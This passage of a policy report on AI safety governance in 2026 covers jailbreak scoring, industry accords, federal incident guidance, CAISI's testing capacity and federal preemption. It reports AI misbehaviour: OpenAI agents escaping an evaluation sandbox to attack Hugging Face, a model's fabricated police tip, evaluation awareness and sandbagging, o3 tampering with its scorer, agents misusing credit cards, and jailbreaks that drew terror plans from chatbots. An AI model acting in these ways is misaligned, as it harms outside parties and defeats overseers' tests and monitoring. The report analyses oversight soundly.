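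Assessors may also disagree about the scores, as CVSS users still do after two decades of refinements to that system. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2024), Wunder and colleagues asked 59 users to re-rate vulnerabilities from an earlier survey, and 68% gave different severity ratings. Jailbreaks will probably be harder to rate consistently, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time and the tools available for comparison keep improving.

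### Monitoring and the Frontier Model Forum

In September 2026 OpenAI offered to write common standards with other frontier developers, "with or without government support". Lehane wanted to start with monitoring models during training, testing and internal use to catch them when they break the limits set for them. OpenAI says it monitored everything Astra did, including its chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. The company was also developing a framework for reporting serious misbehaviour. Lehane presented these standards as an addition to the mandatory rules OpenAI wants, but named no partners and set no date.

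Monitoring is a good place to start, because companies can't report incidents they haven't noticed. According to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Anthropic said one of its models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July and nobody detected it for 72 days. A legal duty to report incidents within 15 days of discovery would have made no difference during that time. The article, by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, counts roughly 30 unauthorised actions by AI agents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October, and estimates that the true number is probably over 80. About half of the incidents reached an outside party.

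The developers already have an organisation that could write a joint standard. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The forum publishes technical reports on subjects such as testing for dangerous capabilities and writing safety frameworks. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information with one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.

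This kind of exchange can prevent harm, since a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on another's. But outsiders have little way to check how much the members share. The forum also depends on its members for funding, so it is better placed to help them agree on a method than to discipline a member that ignores it.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is two pages long including the signatures. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Elon Musk for xAI, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft, which are helping with the jailbreak scale, are not on the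 list.

The signatories agreed to four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes at length:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and they should keep models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
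3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

The companies also promised to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. The accord creates no legal duties, so a company could probably withdraw openly without breaking any law. Lying to customers about having an auditor, however, might violate consumer protection law, which bars deceptive claims. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

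The outside audit is the most useful of the four layers and also the vaguest. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is no common auditor appointed by the government and no single testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and method, and two favourable reports may not mean the same thing. The auditor assesses only whether the controls are "operating as intended", so controls intended to do very little could pass. The reports go to the company's own board, so the public will learn what is in them only if the company publishes them or a law requires it to.

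Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains of a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who will audit the AI auditors. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance services and would benefit from stricter rules about who can do the audits. The question is still fair, because the four commitments don't define what makes an auditor independent or competent.

Most activity since the signing has been preparation. The White House's AI task force adopted its charter in mid-October, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* identifies it as the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced that month and put under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that the task force met the signatories on 3 December and that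 the White House then published dates.

| Date | What the companies should have done |
| --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal team, hired an external auditor, and announced a process for putting the controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopted minimum internal standards for the controls, and held a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The dates improve on the original text because anyone can now check on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor. But the auditors arrive up to a month before the minimum standards, so they may have little to audit against at first. The board meeting commitment is also weak, because the companies say only that they "will aim to" hold it by the end of January.

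Amodei welcomed the accord in his November proposal for a law but argued that a single company backing out of its voluntary commitments would be enough to endanger the public, according to Infocom.

### The agencies' practices for incidents

Seventeen days after the accord, three federal agencies published their own voluntary guidance. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) gives ten practices for developers whose AI agents do something unauthorised during training or testing. NIST's CAISI worked on it with the NSA's AI security centre and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency.

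The guidance is much more specific than the accord. The accord has companies ensure that their models don't hack into systems, and the agencies explain how a developer might prevent this. The developer should give each agent access only to what its task requires, use computers that it discards after a single job, and route any internet connection through a monitored gateway. It should assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in its security. National Law Review describes the later practices, which include keeping logs that agents can't alter and replaying an incident to check that the new controls would have caught it. The developer should also assess the risks before starting a training run, and begin only when its leadership is satisfied.

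The agencies also define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that break the operator's limits. The definition sets no minimum for deaths or damage and applies before release, so it clearly covers the break-in at Hugging Face, which the state laws probably don't cover. The guidance also covers near misses, which a company can learn from before anyone gets hurt.

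Jailbreaks don't count as control incidents if the agent is following an attacker's instructions, so Anthropic's scale can't serve as the severity score that the agencies want developers to use for control incidents. The agencies have left work on such a score for later. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST also plans to update its main guide to incident response, possibly with a separate part on AI misuse and malfunctions.

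Developers should meet any legal reporting duties first. After that, they decide whether to tell CAISI and the NSA anything more about an incident or near miss. So a company can follow the technical advice and still keep an embarrassing failure from both agencies, unless the law requires a report.

Industry also had a part in this guidance. Members of a NIST consortium group on AI agents gave feedback on it, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. NIST had planned the group for organisations that develop and evaluate highly capable agents, many of which would be part of the guidance's audience. But the agencies controlled the final text, which makes it easier for them to include advice that developers find inconvenient.

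One of the ten practices in the guidance is to notify affected parties and share timelines and transcripts with them, so TechRadar's contributor is only partly right to object that it is written for the laboratories and leaves out their victims. The contributor is right that a hospital or government office gets little advice on how to spot somebody else's agent in its systems. CISA (2026) and its foreign partners had issued guidance in May for organisations that adopt AI agents, but a victim may not have adopted any.

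### What companies did with earlier promises

The accord resembles commitments that companies made at the Biden White House. Seven developers signed eight commitments in July 2023, another eight companies joined that September, and Apple signed in July 2024 (White House, 2024). The commitments included testing models with outside experts before release, sharing information about risks, protecting unreleased model weights, and labeling AI-generated images and sound.

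In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) broke the eight commitments into specific criteria and scored all 16 companies on what each had publicly disclosed. The average score was a little over 50%, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83%. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

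These scores measure disclosure, which isn't quite the same as compliance. A company might guard its weights well but not say so, and there are decent security reasons to say little. The study shows that outsiders couldn't confirm about half of the companies' promises, which is a serious problem for a system that relies on public pressure. It doesn't show that the companies broke those promises.

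The next set of promises came from a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies, later 20, agreed to publish safety frameworks before the following summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Each framework was to set thresholds for intolerable risk. The companies also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has used *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* to track the frameworks. By December 2025 it had counted 12 companies with a published policy, or 60% of the 20 signatories. Some companies published late, including xAI, which had only a draft in February 2025, promised a final version within three months and published it in August.

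In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. They also calculated that a company could reach 52% by copying its competitors' best existing practice on each criterion. It is hard to call a practice too demanding when another developer has already adopted it, although some of the criteria may be too demanding for such a young field.

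Since those studies, California has begun requiring large developers to publish a framework and follow it, so the central Seoul promise is now law for some of the companies that made it. But in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, which is hard to reconcile with its Seoul promise not to develop a model whose risks it couldn't control. Nobody penalised Anthropic, because the Seoul commitments included no penalties. The studies' scores are also old by this industry's standards, and some companies would probably score higher today.

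### Europe's code of practice

In July 2025 the European Union published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Independent experts wrote it after consulting developers and many others. No company has to sign, but the code explains how to meet duties in the AI Act that apply anyway. Companies that sign and follow it have a recognised way to show that they comply with the law, and those that refuse have to find another.

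OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole code, although Google complained that the act and the code could slow AI development in Europe. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and objected to the copyright rules in particular. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the act.

Kaplan's second objection is reasonable in principle, since officials shouldn't use a voluntary document to add duties that lawmakers left out. But refusing to sign didn't exempt Meta from the act. Under it, the Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

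Fourteen months later, Meta signed the White House Accord. The accord is far shorter and less demanding than the code, and no law backs it, so Meta gave up much less by signing. The signature is therefore weak evidence that Meta would accept a detailed standard with consequences for violations.

### The chemical industry's experience

AI companies have been making safety promises for only a few years, but the chemical industry has a longer record. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. The American industry's trade association responded later that decade with Responsible Care, a programme of codes on matters such as pollution and plant safety. The association required its members to take part but set no explicit penalties for those that fell short.

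In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared toxic emissions from plants owned by members and non-members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and adjusted for the size and type of plant. Companies that polluted more than similar companies were more likely to join. After joining, members improved no faster than non-members, and the evidence suggested that they improved more slowly.

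The likely explanation is that the companies that polluted most had the most to gain from a better reputation, and membership gave them one whether or not they polluted less. A later study by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) found that members' plants released about 16% more toxicity-weighted air pollution than comparable plants outside the programme. The association later required members to get outside certification.

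The frontier AI accord could work better because its signatories, only six companies, can watch each other more easily than a large trade association's members could, and because a disaster at one would hurt them all. But Bhopal hurt all the chemical companies too, and the association's members still didn't outperform non-members.

King and Lenox could check the chemical industry's claims only because a 1986 law required American plants to report toxic emissions to a public register. No such register exists for AI incidents or test results, so if the accord worked as badly as Responsible Care did in its first decade, researchers might not be able to tell.

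### Voluntary standards as a first draft of law

The best defence of industry-led standards is that legislators can use them later, as happened with safety frameworks. Anthropic published one voluntarily in 2023, OpenAI and Google followed, and companies from several countries promised at the Seoul summit to do the same. By the time California legislated in 2025, lawmakers could see what a framework looked like and knew that developers could produce one. Without those early versions, the law would probably have been vaguer or taken longer to pass.

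The accord allows for the same thing to happen again, stating that as the technology develops, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". If the companies spend 2027 working with auditors, they will learn which checks are practical and what they cost. Congress could use that knowledge if the companies share it.

This route has failed at least once. President Biden's 2023 executive order built on commitments that companies had made to him, but President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. Voluntary standards can also delay legislation by persuading lawmakers that the industry is already dealing with the problem. When lawmakers do act, they may copy the standards' weaknesses along with their strengths. California, for example, made frameworks compulsory but still lets each company choose its own thresholds.

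A standard can also gain force without legislation. The payment card industry requires many merchants to have their systems scanned, and a merchant generally fails if the scan finds a flaw with a CVSS score of 4 or more. This threshold has force because the card companies have power over merchants, which CVSS's designers lacked. Insurers or large customers could use a jailbreak scale similarly, for example by refusing to cover or buy a model with an unrepaired jailbreak rated CJS-3.

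The October practices could also matter in court. National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for whether a developer behaved reasonably, even though the agencies say the practices aren't legal guidance. If an agent damaged a hospital's computers, the hospital's lawyers could ask why the developer hadn't restricted the agent's internet access, as three federal agencies had recommended. The accord would be less useful to the lawyers because it leaves the details of the controls to each company.

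## Whether government testers can keep pace

OpenAI's plan for closing the gap between innovation and governance assigns most of the testing to CAISI. The office received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Its workload has meanwhile grown, since it now tests for five American developers and assesses Chinese models.

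A November investigation by the Associated Press, carried by the Argentine newspaper La Nación, put CAISI's budget at about an eighth of UK AISI's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The funding ratios probably differ because Transformer counts half of a $10 million federal loan spread over two years, which brings CAISI's budget to about $15 million. Both ratios imply a UK AISI budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

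The shortage of money makes hiring hard. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House hearing in July that the experts CAISI needs can easily earn more at private companies. He wants them to come to the government for "tours of duty". CAISI does have some very good people, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on model alignment at OpenAI.

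The office has been less successful at keeping directors. After the White House removed Collin Burns in April, Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, took over and resigned three months later. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* reports that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head. In *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, Bennet (2026) reports that a Commerce official said everyone had understood Fall's appointment to be temporary. That makes his departure less alarming, but Raman was still running both NIST and CAISI in November.

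### The halt in published assessments

In June, administration officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out Trump's order, according to people familiar with the matter cited in a Wall Street Journal story, which Hindustan Times republished as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. These people also said some officials were upset with Cairncross because they thought the order gave a new group work CAISI was already doing.

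CAISI still published assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, but both are Chinese models. For American models, the public depends more on what developers choose to publish. Transformer found that OpenAI's document on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities that UK AISI had discovered and none that CAISI had. CAISI may have reported flaws to the companies privately, but outsiders can't count those when judging its work.

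Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. By then the government had finished the testing framework, which weakened the original reason for the halt. In November, the Associated Press still described CAISI as having stopped publishing its research, and the White House didn't answer the AP's specific questions about CAISI.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political appointees could change or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, also thinks the administration is treating model safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Others believe working closer to Trump could give CAISI more prominence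 and perhaps more money.

The June halt supports the critics, since White House officials were behind it. But CAISI had little influence when it reported only to the Commerce Department. Transformer reports that the office seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government restricted it, and that its findings had little effect on the decision. Closer contact with the White House could give CAISI more influence but also make it harder for staff to publish an unwelcome result.

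### What testers can learn in 30 days

CAISI completed the GLM-5.2 assessment 22 days after Z.ai released the model, so 30 days can be enough for a broad set of tests. But GLM-5.2 has open weights, and a closed model is harder to test because the developer controls the connection. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some outside testers now get days instead of weeks before a release, and that they often share one connection with other testers and soon reach its usage limit.

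These complaints come largely from private evaluators. The government had GPT-5.6 for about a month before OpenAI's limited launch, so it may get better terms than they do. But it still relies on voluntary access. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation group METR, told Axios that evaluators have to stay on a developer's "good side".

Suppose each attempt at a hacking task takes eight hours and the connection allows five attempts at a time. Testers could complete 450 attempts in 30 days, or 45 in three days. If every attempt fails, a standard calculation gives the highest success rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

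1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), where *n* is the number of failed attempts.

| Testing time | Failed attempts | Highest plausible success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 days, one task | 450 | 0.7% |
| 3 days, one task | 45 | 6.4% |
| 30 days, shared among 30 tasks | 15 per task | 18% |

The last row is the most realistic, because testers have many dangers to check. One genuine success is enough to show that the model can do a task, but an attacker with more attempts could still succeed at a task that the model failed in every test. The calculation also assumes that the testers gave the model tools and instructions as good as an attacker's. If they didn't, even 450 failures are weak evidence of what the model could do with better ones.

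Tests become less useful as models improve. Amin Karbasi, chief AI scientist at the networking company Cisco, told Axios that there is "a crisis in benchmarking". When every model scores 95% on a test, the test can't be used to tell them apart, and developers may have trained the models on its questions.

Harder tests are expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, said a client had asked for a version of a popular test in which models must exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. He would have to buy information about those flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million, or 10% to 20% of CAISI's annual appropriation. One AI company told Canal that its model could find new flaws on the open internet instead, which is a worrying suggestion after the break-in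 at Hugging Face.

### Models that recognise a test

Chan also told Axios that models increasingly cheat on evaluations and learn to recognise them. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues measured how well models recognise evaluations by giving them 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asking which were which. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. The study is more than a year old, and today's models are probably better at recognising tests.

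Recognising a test is a problem only if the model then behaves differently. If a model broke its operator's rules in 10% of real tasks, but recognised 80% of tests and always obeyed the rules in those, testers would see violations in only 2% of their runs. A model could also hide a dangerous ability by failing on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Repeating the tests wouldn't correct either error, because the model's behaviour would skew the results in the same way each time.

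Models can inflate their test scores by cheating. METR reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model had cheated in 39 of 128 runs on one set of AI research tasks, for example by tampering with the program that measured its performance. Testers who looked only at the scores would have credited o3 with research skill it hadn't shown.

Checking only the final result can miss even more when testing agents. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies agent evaluations, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. Older tests check only whether the agent made the correct booking. Kapoor and colleagues had encountered this problem in their paper. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000. When the team inspected the records, they found agents misusing credit cards in flight-booking tasks and, in other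 tasks, searching online for the benchmark instead of solving the problem.

UK AISI's tests in July are a more serious example. The agent that invented online identities to get malicious code into an open-source project failed, so a test that recorded only successful attacks would have missed the attempt. But to catch such attempts, testers have to review every step, and if each of 450 runs had 200 steps, they would have 90,000 to review. They can have another model read the steps first, but that model will make mistakes too.

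### What outside testers have found

Even with these limits, government testers have produced useful results. CAISI (2026) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released. Its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier, and its hacking ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released about four months earlier.

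British testers reached a compatible conclusion. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, four to seven months behind closed models in hacking ability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. If the gap stays that short, officials who discover a dangerous cyber ability in a closed American model may have less than half a year before anyone can download a model with the same ability.

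CAISI found that GLM-5.2 helped agents develop cyberattacks and refused fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did. The model seemed to resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models, but that offers limited protection because people who run their own copy can bypass the safeguards entirely.

In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok without telling the developers. It randomly assigned two of the products to a scenario about a bombing and two to one about an attack on the electrical grid. According to MeriTalk (2026), GAO's report is dated 16 October, and GAO released it on 18 November.

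All four products refused requests, removed information or suspended the account, but investigators got past the safeguards each time and obtained usable information in less than 12 hours. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports that every product suggested a location in a major US city, and three suggested when to attack. GAO consulted experts and concluded that the plans were largely viable. It didn't publish the prompts or say which product gave which answer.

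Investigators put the plans together from the products' answers, outside sources and their own experience. GAO said a real attack would also depend on circumstances beyond that information. It agreed with Anthropic that the tests captured one point in time, included too few trials for statistical significance, and couldn't be used to compare the products. The 12-hour figure could also vary with the topic and the user's experience.

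Anthropic's best objection was that GAO had no baseline. To measure how much a chatbot helps, researchers could give one group the chatbot and another only a search engine, then compare their plans. Without the second group, nobody can tell how much of the information the investigators would have found without the chatbot. But GAO showed, without needing the developers' permission, that determined users could get past the safeguards on ordinary commercial accounts.

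The companies said their products had improved since the tests. OpenAI identified three answers that broke its policies and said GPT-6 Astra refused the same prompts. That is encouraging, but investigators who had got past the earlier model's refusals would presumably have tried other prompts on Astra. GAO published its findings about half a year after the tests, a long time for findings about particular models. Covert testing of products already on sale also happens too late to stop a dangerous release.

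### Proposals for better testing

The Federation of American Scientists wants the Defense Department to choose federally funded research centres to check the classified benchmark process. It names MIT Lincoln Laboratory and centres run by MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses and Carnegie Mellon University. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, so the government wouldn't have to create a new testing organisation. The process would resemble FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services, in which outside assessors examine a service and officials decide whether to approve it. The federation concedes that another assessor would take time and money. If the check had to fit within the same 30 days, it could leave less time for the tests.

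Its second proposal is easier to adopt. NIST would consult the NSA and CISA and publish criteria, based on what an organisation does, for becoming a trusted partner. A community bank or local utility could then see whether it qualified for early access to a model. The criteria would reveal nothing about a benchmark or a model's weaknesses.

*AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?*, published in September 2026 by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, finds limits both in today's testing systems and in how the United States governs emerging risks. If that is right, better tests would solve only part of the problem.

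Some evaluators want to test earlier in development. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argues that a badly aligned model can already do harm during training or internal tests. An article in Tech Policy Press compares the present system to a chip factory that inspects its wafers only at the end of the line, where inspectors can tell that a wafer has failed but not which step went wrong. The article proposes that engineers working alongside developers' teams build a public set of CAISI evaluations to run beside the classified ones. Outsiders could check the public tests, but developers could train on them, so CAISI would have to replace them often.

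OpenAI asked for grants to new assessment organisations in its June blueprint, and it has also asked for more resources for CAISI. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, had recommended in November 2025 that Congress fund CAISI properly and that the government make it the lead agency on AI risks (CNAS, 2025).

The House science committee unanimously approved a bill in June that would give the office $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the office needs closer to $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment for that amount. Transformer's sources blamed a procedural rule that kept the committee from going above $20 million.

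With $20 million, CAISI would have about a quarter of UK AISI's budget. With $100 million, it would have slightly more than UK AISI, but OpenAI's blueprint would also give it much more to do. Because the blueprint lets developers release a model when CAISI misses a deadline, CAISI's funding would help determine how many models reach the public before it finishes testing them.

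## From voluntary testing to a national law

Altman had asked Congress to regulate AI long before September 2026. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, he supported licences for certain models. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" (Tech Brew, 2025), and that he wanted "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" (Fortune, 2025). When OpenAI called for mandatory rules in 2026, it partly returned to his 2023 position.

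### How OpenAI came to ask for mandatory rules

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. That August, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to state senator Scott Wiener, who introduced the bill, to oppose it. Kwon argued that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that frontier AI was a matter for the federal government. Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom the same month that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

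In March 2025 OpenAI proposed to the Trump administration that developers work voluntarily with the federal government, including on testing, in exchange for relief from state AI laws. OpenAI counted 781 state AI bills introduced that year.

By June 2026 OpenAI wanted Congress to require testing of the most capable models, but it still opposed mandatory approval. Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026) reported that the company wanted the Commerce Department to hire more scientists with expertise in cybersecurity and biological weapons.

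On 9 September Lehane called for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation" and urged Congress to act before it adjourned. Most of the federal plan came from the June blueprint. The tone was new, though. Lehane promised to support serious bills even if OpenAI would have written them differently, and he wanted shared rules for when development should slow or stop. He also endorsed four California bills:

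- **SB 813** sets up a process for designating organisations qualified to assess AI risks.
- **AB 1405** requires AI auditors to register and meet standards of independence.
- **SB 1119** requires age checks, risk assessments and audits for companion chatbots that children use.
- **AB 1864** requires companies that make synthetic DNA to follow federal screening standards.

OpenAI had declined to endorse some of these bills, but Lehane wrote that the company had reconsidered because of "the recent jump in capabilities". Newsom signed two of them that month, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*.

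On 15 September Lehane told lawmakers at a roundtable in Washington that OpenAI supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would require independent audits of the largest developers. He did not endorse the whole bill, which would also let the government suspend a model. OpenAI's June blueprint had already called for compulsory annual audits, although CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* described the September statement as the first time the company had backed a federal mandate for outside assessment. It may have been the first time OpenAI did so for a particular bill.

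According to *Sam Altman* (Constantin, 2026), Altman wrote the same week that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress and that pacing AI did not mean stopping it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated for a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible and said so publicly the next day.

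In a brief investigation published in August, the evaluation group METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Nobody had told them to attack a real company, and they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation scored them.

Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026) reported on 29 July that OpenAI "changed tack" after two of its agents went rogue. The number of agents turned out to be far higher. The timing also fits poorly, because OpenAI had already asked for required testing and audits on 2 June. On 15 July, five days before the company knew that its agents were involved, Lehane repeated the blueprint's calls for independent audits, incident reporting, security standards and whistleblower protections.

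The break-in better explains two of Lehane's requests in September, because both address what went wrong at Hugging Face. One was that developers notify organisations whose security their models get past, and the other was that they monitor models for misbehaviour during testing and internal use.

Lehane cited GPT-6 Astra's capabilities and early evidence that AI was speeding up AI research as reasons for the overall change. Those reasons are hard to separate from the break-in, because the attack also showed what the models could do. But judging by the dates alone, the break-in seems to have strengthened and broadened a position OpenAI already held.

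### Altman's statement of 30 November

Hours after Amodei published his five rules for a federal law, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a shorter essay, *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed two principles for common standards. The first would limit how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, though developers could relax the limits as safety methods and human abilities improve. The second would require a developer to demonstrate adequate safeguards before going past each of a series of capability thresholds.

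Altman admitted on X that this was "not a natural position for me", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). He had told senators 18 months earlier that regulation shouldn't slow OpenAI down.

The thresholds would rest mainly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next token a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of about 8, and a better model has a lower perplexity. Perplexity takes little computation to measure and changes smoothly as models improve. But it depends on the text and on how each company splits that text into tokens, so companies would need to agree on both. It also doesn't measure abilities that a model gains from better tools or more time to work on a task. Altman and Brockman would use other evaluations alongside it, and they want the first threshold to depend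 on whether people can still monitor the model.

The essay is about what developers should do together. It leaves the question of how far AI should exceed human intelligence to "society", but doesn't mention Congress, a bill or a regulator. Amodei had asked for a law the same day. The essay neither withdraws OpenAI's September request nor adds to it.

### Preemption and reverse federalism

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state laws, which is called preemption. Congress can specify in a law which state rules it preempts. If it doesn't, courts may still set aside a state rule when a company can't obey both that rule and the federal law.

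OpenAI's strategy for getting a national law is "reverse federalism", in which big states pass very similar laws, companies treat them as a single standard, and Congress eventually adopts it. Semafor reported in June that the company was pushing this plan to make up for the lack of a federal law. Lehane argues that a federal law would be easier to pass if it followed rules that California, New York and Illinois already had.

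There is some evidence that it works. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared a House draft from June with the three state laws and found that the draft closely matched their requirements for safety frameworks, public reports and incident reporting.

The plan's weakness is that states are meant to experiment and copy each other at the same time. Lehane warned in July against "policy creep" and wanted states to keep to three core elements: a safety framework, incident reports and audits. If every state did so, nobody would learn whether a stricter law worked better. By September he was more flexible, writing that harmonisation "does not mean freezing requirements in place".

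### A federal ceiling or a federal floor

A federal ceiling would stop states from setting stricter rules than the national one, while a federal floor would let them. New York's law, for example, requires developers to report a serious incident within 72 hours. If Congress gave them 15 days, developers would have 15 days everywhere under a ceiling. Under a floor, New York's 72-hour limit would still apply, but a state that allowed 30 days would have to follow the federal limit.

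Companies prefer a ceiling because it gives them one set of rules. At a panel on 1 December, Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, gave an example of conflicting state laws: some require a website to check users' ages, while others limit the personal information it can collect to do so. Schruers also expects inconsistent rules to be hardest on small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

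CCIA's numbers are less convincing. Its chief economist estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the figure is based on the group's own assumptions. The group also counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, but these cover all kinds of AI. Three main laws cover frontier safety, and they are nearly the same.

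Supporters of a floor reply that Congress is slow and may set a weak standard. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, said at the panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI", so even a temporary freeze on state laws could leave people unprotected against new risks. He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and keep children's safety, deepfakes and fraud for the states. This division is quite close to OpenAI's.

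With a floor, judges would also have to decide whether to compare state and federal laws rule by rule or as a whole. For example, a state might require faster incident reports than Congress does but no audits.

The companies have been clearer about wanting national rules than about what should happen to stricter state ones:

| Company | Position |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI | A ceiling for frontier safety, with states free to act until Congress does and to regulate matters such as child safety afterwards |
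| Anthropic | Opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025, but accepted that a federal transparency standard could replace state rules |
| Google | Asked the administration in 2025 to preempt state rules on frontier AI |
| Meta | Set up political groups in 2025 to support state candidates who oppose strict AI rules |
| xAI | Sued over Colorado's AI law |

Meta's and xAI's entries show only that they oppose some state laws, so they probably prefer a ceiling. All of these positions predate the floor that Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed in November.

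### The FRONTIER Act

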